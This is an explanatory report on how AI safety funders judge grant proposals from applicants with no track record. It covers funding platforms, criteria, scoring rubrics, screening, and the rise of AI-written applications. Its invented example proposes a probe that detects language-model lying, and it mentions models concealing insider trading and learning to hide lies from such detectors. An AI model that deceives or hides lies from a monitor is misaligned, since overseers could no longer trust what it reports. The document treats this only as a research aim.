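# Evaluating AI safety grant proposals from applicants with little or no track record

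## Who funds newcomers in AI safety and what the funder has to judge

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse, or a system acting on aims its makers never intended. Charitable funds, governments and AI companies pay for much of this research through grants. Some applicants have no university, company or charity behind them and have published nothing. Grant reviewers usually rely on an applicant's track record, meaning past work that others can inspect, such as papers, code, posts and finished projects. A newcomer has little or none, so the funder has to decide based on a few pages of writing and perhaps a phone call.

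### What a small proposal contains

Application forms can be very short. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026 and lets several donors share applications and reviews, asks only four questions. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) lists them as what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. A typical answer covers a research question, a method, a plan with dates, a budget, a short biography and a theory of change (the steps by which the project would reduce risk from AI).

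The example below is invented, but its grant size is realistic. In *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026), a volunteer with a full-time job asked how someone in that position could use grantmaking.ai, another new platform. Brooks, its lead developer, suggested asking for the least money that would let the person quit their job, and used a figure of $30,000 for six months.

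| Part | What the invented applicant writes |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Can a simple detector tell from a language model's internal activity that the model is lying? |
| Method | Train a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations) on freely downloadable models, with 2,000 prompts that tell the model either to answer truthfully or to lie |
| Plan | Months 1–2: write the prompts. Months 3–4: train the probe and test it on prompts held back from training. Months 5–6: try it on a second family of models and write up |
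| Budget | $24,000 for living costs ($4,000 a month), $4,500 for computing, $1,500 in reserve |
| Biography | Five years as a web developer, one online course in AI safety, no papers, no public machine-learning code |
| Theory of change | AI companies run the probe on their models, catch deception early, and retrain or withdraw a model before it does harm |

The proposal's value depends on its central claim that the probe will detect deception in any language model, including models far more capable than today's. A reviewer can check the budget in a minute. Someone who has trained probes could probably say within an hour whether the method is sensible, and might point out that a model told to lie may look quite different inside from one that lies unprompted. But the funder could not settle the central claim with any test before deciding, because most of the models it covers do not exist yet.

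### Where such a person can apply in late 2026

Until 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known first place for newcomers to apply. An old application form invited requests of roughly $10,000 to $100,000, for instance to spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and write blog posts about it. EA Funds, which ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund's managers then decided to step back and close it. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applications and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million helps to start a successor with a new full-time team. The successor's page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, lists individuals first among the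 people the fund wants to support.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is a surviving spin-off of the Long-Term Future Fund. Its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* shows grants ranging from $12,321 for a four-month research visit to $231,608 for two years of surveys, all from the team's earlier work at the Long-Term Future Fund. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, listed the spin-off in early 2026 as not taking applications, but applicants can still seek its money through Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who runs that platform, wrote in his announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that the fund was putting about $2 million into the first round. Donors on the platform either rank projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and donors who want the same project split the cost.

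Manifund, a US charity, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who award grants on their own judgement, so an applicant has to convince only one person. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025 and that Manifund was still raising money for the 2026 programme. One of its 2023 grants resembles the invented request. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of independent research, although he had already been doing such research for six months. Manifund publishes each regrant with the regrantor's reasons and can veto grants. It also pays out the grants for grantmaking.ai, whose round Manifund (2026) describes as open to career changers if their earlier accomplishments justify it.

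The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on his giving, has far more money but will not recommend a grant to a lone researcher. A newcomer needs a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to host the project and receive the money, before the fund will read the proposal.

| Where to apply | Size | Individuals | Early October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
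| Transformative AI Fund, run by EA Funds | Typically $10,000–$150,000, rarely over $300,000 | Yes | Always open |
| *Lightcone Commons* | No fixed size; $15–25 million expected in the first round | Yes | Rolling; first-round deadline passed in August, next round due to resolve in January 2027 |
| grantmaking.ai, paid out by Manifund | $5,000–$50,000 | Yes, even without a legal entity | Main decisions due by 28 July; late applications only while money remains |
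| Regrantors at Manifund | Successes it cites range from $2,500 to $335,000 | Yes | Open, if a regrantor takes an interest |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million across all 2026 rounds | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Main round closed in April; faster "speculation grants" continue |

The big institutional programmes mostly work at a larger scale, and several had closed by October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs *The Alignment Project* with industry and charitable partners. The fund's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and over 60 projects shared more than £27 million in the first round. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short application used to select who writes a full one (UK AI Security Institute, *How to apply*, 2025). In February 2026 the government expected to open a second round that summer, according to a copy of its announcement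 at the grants aggregator Granted AI, but by August the institute was calling a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered up to $5 million per grant in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which closed on 17 May according to *Funding*. It also backed a call that suited outsiders better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited independent as well as academic researchers to apply by 9 August for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in this area, finds most of its grantees itself and otherwise publishes requests for proposals on particular topics. Its request on AI governance closed on 25 January, according to Granted AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint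 body, is keeping the remaining money in its *AI Safety Fund* for narrowly scoped projects.

### The decision as a forecast

A funder who reads the $30,000 proposal has to predict what will happen if the applicant gets the money. Put roughly, the grant is worth making if

$$pV - hH > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *V* the value of a success, *h* the chance that it does harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the value of the best other use of the same money. The product *hH* is one way to express downside risk. Suppose the funder thinks a success would be worth $600,000, sees no risk of harm, and could otherwise get $30,000 of value for its $30,000. At a 5% chance of success the grant exactly breaks even. At 10% it is worth twice its cost. The whole decision then turns on telling a 5% applicant from a 10% applicant, and it is hard to see how anybody could do that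 reliably from a page of text.

Funders who support newcomers to AI safety expect most of their grants to fail. EA Funds predicts that most grants from its new fund will achieve little or nothing and that an occasional large success will make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. A failed grant is therefore weak evidence that the decision to fund it was bad. A funder would need to make many grants and wait years to find out whether its forecasts are any good.

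Someone still has to decide what counts as success. Manifund's favourite example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation which won a $160 million grant. Manifund treats the early money like a shareholding and estimates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting altogether. The estimate comes from an appeal for donations. It reflects how much a later funder was willing to pay, which is some evidence of good work, but it doesn't measure whether any AI system became safer.

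The same trouble arises outside AI with much more ordinary projects. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants programme across many fields, and one grant backed a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival reform that its opponents had put up as a distraction passed, so the city got a new voting method anyway. The blog's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* leaves open whether to count this as a success, and suggests that the November 2027 elections might offer a clue.

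Most funders would use past work to make the forecast less of a guess. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a preference for people already seen doing good things "in the wild" over people with good applications. That preference is sound because applicants have every incentive to pitch hard, which Habryka says often makes evaluating them adversarial. Completed work is harder to exaggerate than a plan, but a newcomer can offer the funder little besides a plan.

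### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a grant the funder should have refused, and a false negative is a refusal of a project it should have supported. The standard in both cases is what a well-informed funder would have done, so a sensible long shot that fails isn't automatically a false positive.

A grant that should not have been made wastes money from the funder and its donors, and deprives the next applicant in line of funding. The grantee can lose too, after giving up a job for six months of work that leads nowhere. If the project does damage, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

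A false negative first harms the applicant. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that people who can't get money in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job. It also harms whoever would have benefited from the research, but they never learn of the mistake and the funder seldom does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gives rejected applicants no feedback and generally does not follow what its grantees do afterwards, so it has little chance to discover false negatives or false positives.

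A bad grant stays in a public database beside the grantmaker's name, while a good proposal that the same grantmaker rejected leaves no entry. This difference probably makes funders more cautious. Funders also sometimes reject proposals that they know might be good. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that the programme sometimes couldn't evaluate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable funding it. *ACX Grants Results*, from an earlier round, gave two further reasons for rejecting projects: the programme couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them, or a reviewer feared that their success would help terrorists, dictators or researchers who make AI more powerful.

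A refusal does less damage when the applicant has other possible funders. *Lightcone Commons* imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so more readers can see each one. But the extra readers help only to the extent that they judge differently, and Zvi warns that cautious regranting organisations tend to make correlated mistakes.

### Why AI safety is a harder case than an established science

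A funder in a mature field can send a proposal to several specialists who have run the same kind of experiment and broadly agree on what a good result looks like. AI safety has fewer such people. In the discussion under *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a fund manager said the fund made about 250 grants a year with roughly 1.5 full-time staff, and an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Other funders have since set up large programmes, so those staffing figures are out of date. The shortage of deep knowledge may last longer. The outgoing manager who wrote EA Funds' closing announcement thinks that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience in it, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to gain that understanding.

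The Long-Term Future Fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations and reviewed grants on the side. Such reviewers know the field but have less time for each application. Zvi, who has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, says the job officially takes 30 hours in a 2026 round with over 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application if divided equally. Part-time experts in a small field also know the applicants. A commenter on the closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the money.

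The methods are also new. In January 2024 a Manifund regrantor gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate to build a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Manifund describes the result, the WMDP benchmark, as the standard test in research on "unlearning", which tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model. A funder who received an unlearning proposal a year earlier could not have asked for a score on that test. In parts of AI safety, tests are developed at almost the same time as the work they measure, and a newcomer's proposal may include its own test, which the funder also has to judge.

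Some proposals also make claims about systems that nobody has built. A drug company can test a drug on the kind of patient who will eventually take it, but the invented applicant can test a probe only on current models. A more capable model might represent a lie differently or learn to hide it. The funder could pay for six months of careful work, receive a report of 95% accuracy on two families of models, and still not know whether the central claim is true.

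## Choosing the criteria

A funder has to choose its criteria before it can compare a web developer's $30,000 proposal with others. This choice makes a large difference to applicants with no past work to show. Several AI safety funders publish their criteria.

### Two published lists

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund calls itself ARM Fund for short. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* sets out seven factors on which its grantmakers broadly agree:

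- Theory of change: the fund prefers a concrete picture of how the work would reduce risk from AI, but will accept a vaguer one if the project looks good enough.
- Track record: earlier valuable work counts in an applicant's favour, especially if it is close to the proposed project.
- Marginal impact: the question is what the extra money would achieve. A researcher who does good work with $100,000 may have no productive use for millions.
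- Hits-based giving: like EA Funds, the fund accepts long odds for the chance of a large success. Its example is a niche policy proposal that everyone may ignore but that could influence national governments.
- Information value: funders can learn from a grant whether a new kind of work is worth supporting. The team's first grant for Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety was partly a test of this sort, made when other funders were sceptical of the format.
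- Field-wide effects: the fund wants the field to grow healthily, and avoids people who might commit academic fraud or make open inquiry harder.
- Downside risk: the fund tries to screen out projects that could do serious harm, above all by speeding up AI progress or by making dangerous AI look safe ("safety-washing").

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses expressions of interest in its Alignment Project against five questions:

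- Is the proposal relevant? It must fit the programme's aims and define its problem well.
- Is it feasible? It needs clear objectives, a method, and a timetable and budget that are realistic.
- Is it innovative? It should go beyond an incremental improvement on existing work.
- Is it actionable? It should produce tangible outputs and explain how they would reach the people who could use them.
- Are the team and the resources it requests likely to deliver?

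The Alignment Project's questions about feasibility and the team are about *p*, the chance of success, in the inequality *pV − hH > C*. The other three are mostly about *V*, the value of a success. None of the questions deals directly with *hH*, the expected harm. The feasibility question mentions risks and how to mitigate them, but in context these seem to be risks to the project. ARM Fund lists expected harm and also asks what difference the money would make. It has no separate test of novelty, so its grantmakers could fund a repeat of an important experiment.

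The lists also reflect different attitudes to failure. ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and expects to profit from a few. The Alignment Project wants a realistic plan and a team that will probably carry it out, which is a harder standard for applicants of unknown ability to meet.

### What the lists ask of a newcomer

ARM Fund says it is very open to applicants with no prior experience specifically in AI safety, provided they have "other signals indicating that they may do great work in the field". It doesn't explain which signals count. The exemption also covers only a lack of experience in AI safety, not a lack of research experience in general. A physicist with ten papers has plenty of research experience, while the invented applicant with the lie-detecting probe has none.

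The Alignment Project wants the team to have the necessary expertise, experience and track record. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI nonetheless welcomes people who are just beginning to explore the subject and hopes to attract researchers from fields that have never considered it. The application form suggests that AISI has in mind beginners with a record in another field. Applicants link to a LinkedIn profile or a list of their publications and name up to five earlier outputs relevant to the project, such as papers, patents or products. An established computer scientist who is new to alignment could fill that in easily. The web developer might list a piece of software, but would have to argue that it was relevant.

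An individual may not reach the five questions. The guidance requires every applicant to name a university, non-profit or company, with its registration number, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) repeats that applicants must be affiliated with one. The programme's web page, however, invites independent teams. A lone applicant would probably have needed to find a host organisation or register a company first.

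Coefficient Giving took a position between these two in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects. It expected most research projects to have a leader with a record of high-quality research, but was open to others if the project was "particularly well-scoped and promising", and suggested that such applicants name experienced advisers. A newcomer can narrow a question and find a good adviser within weeks. Coefficient Giving also counted evidence of promise as part of "track record", and separately listed strategic judgement, meaning the ability to make sensible decisions under uncertainty and explain the reasoning.

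### What a reviewer can judge from the page

A reviewer can judge only a few of these criteria from the proposal alone: whether the objectives are clear, whether the budget adds up, whether six months is enough for the listed steps, and whether the applicant has stated a theory of change. These are also the parts that an applicant can most easily improve by writing well or by asking a language model to write them.

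Other criteria depend on facts about the person that a proposal can't show, such as whether they finish what they start and report disappointing results honestly. ARM Fund's concern about fraud also belongs here, since applicants probably wouldn't disclose it.

The other criteria require knowledge of the field. To judge novelty, a reviewer has to know what others have already tried, and to judge marginal impact, who else might fund the work. Even when the theory of change is clear, the reviewer has to be able to tell whether AI companies would really do what the applicant expects.

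The probe proposal shows how much this knowledge matters. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) had already described probes that were trained on prompts telling a model to be honest or deceptive, then tested in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. A reviewer who didn't know that paper could easily find the invented proposal original and fail to ask what it adds to the earlier work.

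Here is how ARM Fund's factors might apply to it:

| Factor | What the reviewer must know about | Likely view of the $30,000 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of change | The field | Clear, but no AI company has said it would use the probe |
| Track record | The person | None; five years of web development and one course are the only signals |
| Marginal impact | The person and the field | Fairly good: the money would let the applicant work full time |
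| Hits-based giving | The field | A reliable lie detector would be very valuable, so long odds are acceptable |
| Information value | The field | Some: the test on a second family of models could give a useful answer |
| Field-wide effects | The person | Unknown without references |
| Downside risk | The field | Small, though a company could cite a weak probe as proof of honesty |

The Alignment Project's questions give a less favourable result:

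| Question | What the reviewer must know about | Likely view of the $30,000 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | The field | Yes |
| Feasible | Mostly the proposal | Yes for building and testing a probe; no for proving that it works on every model |
| Innovative | The field | Doubtful, given the earlier work |
| Actionable | The proposal and the field | Mostly: prompts, code and a write-up, but no named user |
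| Team likely to deliver | The person | No evidence |

The applicant would probably be rejected under the five questions, because they have no good answer to the one about the team and their request is well below the £50,000 at which the programme's grants usually start. ARM Fund's factors give newcomers a better chance but leave more to the individual manager's judgement. It would be reasonable for a manager to fund the applicant after finding one convincing signal, such as a small working probe the applicant had built over a few weekends, and to refuse after finding none.

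### The dispute over scoring rubrics

Unlike a list of criteria, a scoring rubric sets how many points each criterion is worth and describes what earns them. Neither ARM Fund nor AISI publishes one. ARM Fund's managers each give an application a single overall score, and AISI mentions pre-defined criteria but doesn't publish a scale.

In June 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a US group that had campaigned for AI legislation, argued that AI safety funders should use published rubrics. He made the argument at the end of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series in which he also accuses the major funders of relying too heavily on staff with research backgrounds. He had earlier spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. A programme there could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing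 as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be counted, and everyone could see the final scores.

He says AI safety funders gave him nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) praised his group's policy ideas in its rejection letter but doubted the group's "political aptitudes", and gave no score or benchmark for either. He could match the letter to at most three of the six considerations on the funder's published list. Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, told him only that it had seen more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. He had a stake in this, since these decisions helped to close his organisation. Rejection letters are also weak evidence of what happens inside a funder, which may keep detailed notes it never sends. But when he asked a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager confirmed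 that the fund had no formal criteria.

The manager added that no functional fund in the world had them, though the homelessness programmes seem to contradict this. His better argument was that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. If one manager cares most about a sound mathematical idea and another about a person's persistence, a common rubric would average out a disagreement that the fund wants to keep. The former head answered that each manager could publish a personal rubric.

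Another grantmaker has defended informal judgement by comparing grants to start-up investments. On this view, the important question is whether the plan will work, and the evidence for that differs from project to project. Scoring applications with fixed points would favour prestigious applicants and encourage everyone else to write for the scoring sheet, an example of Goodhart's law (once people are rewarded for scoring well on a measure, it stops measuring what it used to). A grantmaker who instead predicts what each plan will achieve can later check where the predictions were wrong.

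The former head thinks good design mostly solves the problem of gaming. Homeless shelters can't easily fake clean beds, and a funder worried about pointless meetings with politicians can score the quality of the meetings as well as the number. He also thinks a grantmaker who disagrees with the points total should write down why and then overrule it.

Replies to his post from the funders' side were more about staffing. One respondent said that few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, so funds end up with many part-time reviewers, and recruiting and assessing each one takes time. That may explain the short letters, but it is a weak argument against rubrics, since a reviewer with ten hours a week would benefit from a clear scoring sheet at least as much as a full-time one. One manager had once favoured a common unit, the "micro-doom", meaning a one-in-a-million reduction in the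 chance of catastrophe. Funders could then compare any two projects by micro-dooms averted per dollar. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses.

The former head was writing about governance grants, most of them to organisations, and only part of his argument applies to technical newcomers. Writing down the criteria should help in any field, if only because a reviewer who likes an applicant must then claim specific merits for them. Tying points to results is harder, because an advocacy group or a shelter has last year's figures while the web developer has only a plan. A well-written paragraph about methods is also much easier to fake than clean beds. His advice on expertise, that funders describe the kinds of experience they want and give points for each one present, could even harm newcomers. If those kinds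 are papers and research jobs, an unpublished applicant will always score zero. A funder that wants to support newcomers would have to give points for other things, such as working code.

### What research on prediction found

Psychologists have studied a version of this dispute since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In holistic (or "clinical") judgement, a person looks at all the information and forms an overall view. In mechanical judgement, a fixed rule combines the same kind of information into a prediction. That information can include an expert's opinion, because "mechanical" refers only to how the information is combined.

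*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. The rules were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clearly less accurate in 8. There was little difference in the other 65, although a rule would often have been cheaper to use.

Hiring is closer to grantmaking. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) compared ways of combining the same information about job applicants and students. Mechanical combination produced predictions that correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, against 0.28 for holistic combination (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate whom the holistic method puts in the top half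 has about a 59% chance of belonging there, compared with just under 65% for the mechanical method. That gain is useful to a funder that makes hundreds of decisions, but the mechanical method would still be wrong about many individuals.

This evidence supports the rubric side more strongly than the former head's own proposal does. The advantage comes from using a rule to combine the information, so if reviewers may overrule the total whenever they can write a justification, much of the holistic method returns. Meehl accepted a narrow exception, usually explained with a broken leg. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Proof that an applicant had invented a reference would justify the same kind of exception, but a reviewer's feeling that an applicant is special would not, because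 holistic judges have such feelings all the time and the rules outperformed judgments that included them.

The start-up comparison still holds in part, because a reviewer has to spot problems such as the flaw in training a probe on lies a model was instructed to tell. But the reviewer can record that flaw as a low score for feasibility and use a rule to combine the scores. On this evidence, scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores by a fixed formula looks better than asking for one overall impression. This is an inference from other fields, since nobody appears to have run that comparison on AI safety grants.

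### Rubrics without results

In hiring and admissions, researchers can check a selection method against supervisors' ratings or grades a year or two later. Many of the rules in these studies had weights fitted to past results. AI safety funders, who hope for rare successes, have few results they could use to fit weights.

Without results a funder has to guess the weights, and the guess can decide who gets the money. Suppose a reviewer scores two invented applicants from 0 to 4 on the Alignment Project's five questions:

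| Applicant | Relevant | Feasible | Innovative | Actionable | Team | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web developer with the probe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Experienced researcher with a marginal topic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

With equal weights, the researcher and the developer tie. If the funder counts the team score twice, the researcher wins 15 to 11. If it counts the relevance score twice, the developer wins 15 to 13. Both weightings are transparent and consistent, but the funder can't tell from the scoring sheet which would pick the better project.

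Equal weights are a respectable fallback. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described graduate students whom an admissions committee had rated before they started. The committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later view of the students, while an equally weighted sum of test score, grades and quality of college reached 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because it covers only students the committee had chosen to admit. Equal weights also work only if a higher score on each criterion makes success more likely. That is a safe assumption for grades, but being "innovative" could raise or lower a beginner's chance of success, because an inexperienced person may fail to finish a project that relies on an ambitious new method.

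Scoring track record also doesn't help to separate applicants when all of them are new. If they all score zero for past work, their ranking depends on the criteria that reward a good proposal, and a funder could consistently choose the applicants who write best.

Scores at least give the funder something to check later. In the forum discussion *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager hoped to compare the fund's scores with how its grants turned out. If highly scored grants did no better than the rest, separate scores might show whether the managers had misjudged the people, the plans or the field, which a single overall score wouldn't. The funder would also need to look up some of the applicants it refused, to see whether any it had turned down because of a zero for the team later did good work.

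## Screening a large number of applications

Funders can't carefully score several hundred proposals on five or seven criteria, so they first cut the pool to a size they can read. This cut often removes more applicants than all the later steps combined, and screeners have only a few minutes for each application.

### Eligibility, short forms and desk rejection

An eligibility rule is the easiest way to cut a pool of applications, because an administrator can apply it without judging the ideas. In June 2026 CRANE (2026), a British network of cyber security researchers, offered up to £50,000 each for pilot projects. Applicants had to be full members of the network and work for an organisation that can receive public research money. PhD students without a research job and people based solely in industry could not apply. These rules would exclude the web developer with the lie-detecting probe,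 regardless of the probe's quality.

Some funders also limit how many applications they will accept, which administrators call demand management. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes three forms. Limits on how often a researcher may apply to one funder are very rare. Restrictions on resubmitting a rejected proposal are fairly common but cause anger, and in 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) dropped a plan to tighten its own. Most often, the funder caps the number of bids from each university, which then has to choose between its own researchers and may have little experience of doing so. Such a cap shuts out unaffiliated applicants, who have no university to put them forward, unless the funder reserves some places for them.

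An expression of interest cut the pool of applicants in the Alignment Project, but it doesn't always do so. CRANE made one compulsory but asked only for names, institutions, a title, keywords and a budget range. This helped CRANE organise the reviewing but gave it almost no information about the ideas.

Short application forms save time for applicants and evaluators. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that ran the EA Grants programme in 2017, thought a long application would take more time than it was worth for small, speculative grants. It admitted that this disadvantaged projects that were hard to describe briefly, and it asked some applicants for more detail. A mathematical proposal in AI alignment, for example, may need a page just to state the problem.

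After these checks, staff turn down some applications without sending them to specialists, which is called desk rejection. EA Grants received 722 applications, and three staff members rejected 413 (57%) that clearly didn't meet the criteria. The staff scored the remaining 309 on track record, values and plans, and combined the scores using weights meant to reflect how well each category predicted success. They interviewed 63 people, most of them in three ten-minute interviews, funded 22, and passed 11 on to Open Philanthropy.

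The staff scored the written applications without seeing names, which probably helped applicants with no reputation. Track record still counted, and many of the most promising applications came from people already deeply involved in the effective altruism community.

The programme took about 740 staff hours, or 34 for each grant it made, although much of that time went into setting it up. The Centre received more applications than it expected, so the first readers had less time for each one than they wanted. They struggled most with proposals that looked promising but lay outside their expertise. They referred some to Open Philanthropy and turned most down. Any generalist screener may likewise turn down a newcomer's promising technical proposal because they lack the expertise to judge it.

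### How many applicants get through

This section covers two programmes for small or unusual projects and two large public funders. The ERC figures come from ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. The figures for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, come from *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026).

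| Round | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EA Grants, 2017 | 722 | 22 | 3% |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | About 600, asking for about $150 million | $5–10 million (an evaluator's forecast) | 3–7% of the money |
| ERC Starting Grants, call closed October 2026 | 7,710 | About 373 (planned) | 5% |
| UKRI, all competitive grants | Nearly twice as many as in 2017 | – | 19%, down from 36% |

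A low acceptance rate can reflect a shortage of money as well as weak proposals. An evaluator for Lightspeed Grants, a quick funding round that drew many AI safety applicants, found $15–20 million of requests that met his usual standard and guessed that he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected the round to pay out only $5–10 million, so some applicants who met his standard were likely to be rejected.

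### What a screen does to the pool

Suppose 800 people apply and 80 of their projects are fundable, meaning that a well-informed funder with enough money would support them. That 10% is close to the share of requested money that the Lightspeed evaluator wanted to grant. Now suppose a quick screen passes 90% of the fundable projects and 30% of the rest:

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 720 = 72 + 216 = 288$$

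The funder now has 288 applications to read closely, and a quarter of them are fundable. The screen has removed nearly two-thirds of the work but rejected 8 good projects.

The fundable projects that a screen rejects may come disproportionately from newcomers. Suppose 70 fundable projects come from established researchers and 10 from newcomers. A screen that passes 67 of the first group and 5 of the second keeps 90% of the fundable projects overall, but loses half of those from newcomers. A programme that wants to support newcomers therefore has to measure their pass rate separately.

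### Applications that cost almost nothing to write

The number of grant applications has been growing quickly. The Research on Research Institute collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. According to its *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of about a third between 2024 and 2025. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

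Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the study, think AI played a significant part. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that they also say nobody can yet pinpoint how much of the change it explains. Other causes are plausible. Salmon points out that money is tighter in Britain and that some fields have fewer calls for applications, which pushes more people towards each one.

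The ERC's latest Starting Grant call shows how hard the causes are to separate. It received 60% more applications than the year before, while its planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million. Together these changes cut an applicant's average chance of a grant from roughly 9% to 5%; the smaller budget alone would have lowered it only to about 8%. Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu who has sat on an ERC panel, told ERR News that AI is a major factor. She had seen many more applications that looked largely machine-written, with dull ideas and sometimes references to papers that don't exist. But she was describing the previous round, which accepted only researchers between two and seven years past their doctorate. The new call was open to researchers up to ten years past it, and that change alone could account for much of the increase.

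US agencies report the same problem when they buy goods and services. An adviser at the Department of Transportation said that a request to industry used to bring in "maybe 10" responses and now brings in 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us". He was speaking from memory at a software company's conference, so his figures are anecdotal. FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, which quotes him, also reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked vendors how it could tell a company with proven ability from one with a well-written AI response.

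Grant reviewers can now learn less about applicants from how well their proposals are written. Writing a clear proposal with a sensible method and timetable used to take days of work and some knowledge of the field. Many people who lacked the time or knowledge gave up or sent in something visibly confused. An AI agent can now read an applicant's earlier work, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals, and produce a complete application in a small fraction of the time.

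In the probe proposal, for example, a paragraph about the problem with training on instructed lies might once have impressed a reviewer because it suggested that the applicant had thought about the method's main weakness. Today the applicant could have pasted it from a chatbot without understanding it. The paragraph may still be correct and the plan good, but the paragraph is much weaker evidence of whether the applicant could carry out the plan. A four-question form like the one on *Lightcone Commons* is even easier to fill in this way.

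The average proposal seems to have become more presentable. In the RoRI figures, 5% of applications fell below the funders' quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, so the threshold now screens out very few. Moora saw no such rise in scientific quality. Both could be right if the writing has improved more than the ideas.

Extra applications and better writing both damage the screen in the earlier example:

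| Round | Applications | Share of unfundable ones that pass | Left to read closely | Fundable among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 800 | 30% | 288 | 72 (25%) |
| With 800 more unfundable applications | 1,600 | 30% | 528 | 72 (14%) |
| The same, with better writing | 1,600 | 60% | 984 | 72 (7%) |

If the funder can still read only 288 applications and picks them at random from the 528, it will see about 39 of the original 80 fundable projects. To get back to 288 without losing any more fundable projects, it would need a screen that passes only 14% of the unfundable applications, instead of 30%. Moora thinks that a good, original idea in a well-written application still has roughly the same chance as before, but that would be true only if reviewers had time to find it.

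### What funders are doing about it

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health made applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. A ban could also deter honest applicants who want help with their English. CRANE allowed applicants to use AI as long as they took responsibility for the content.

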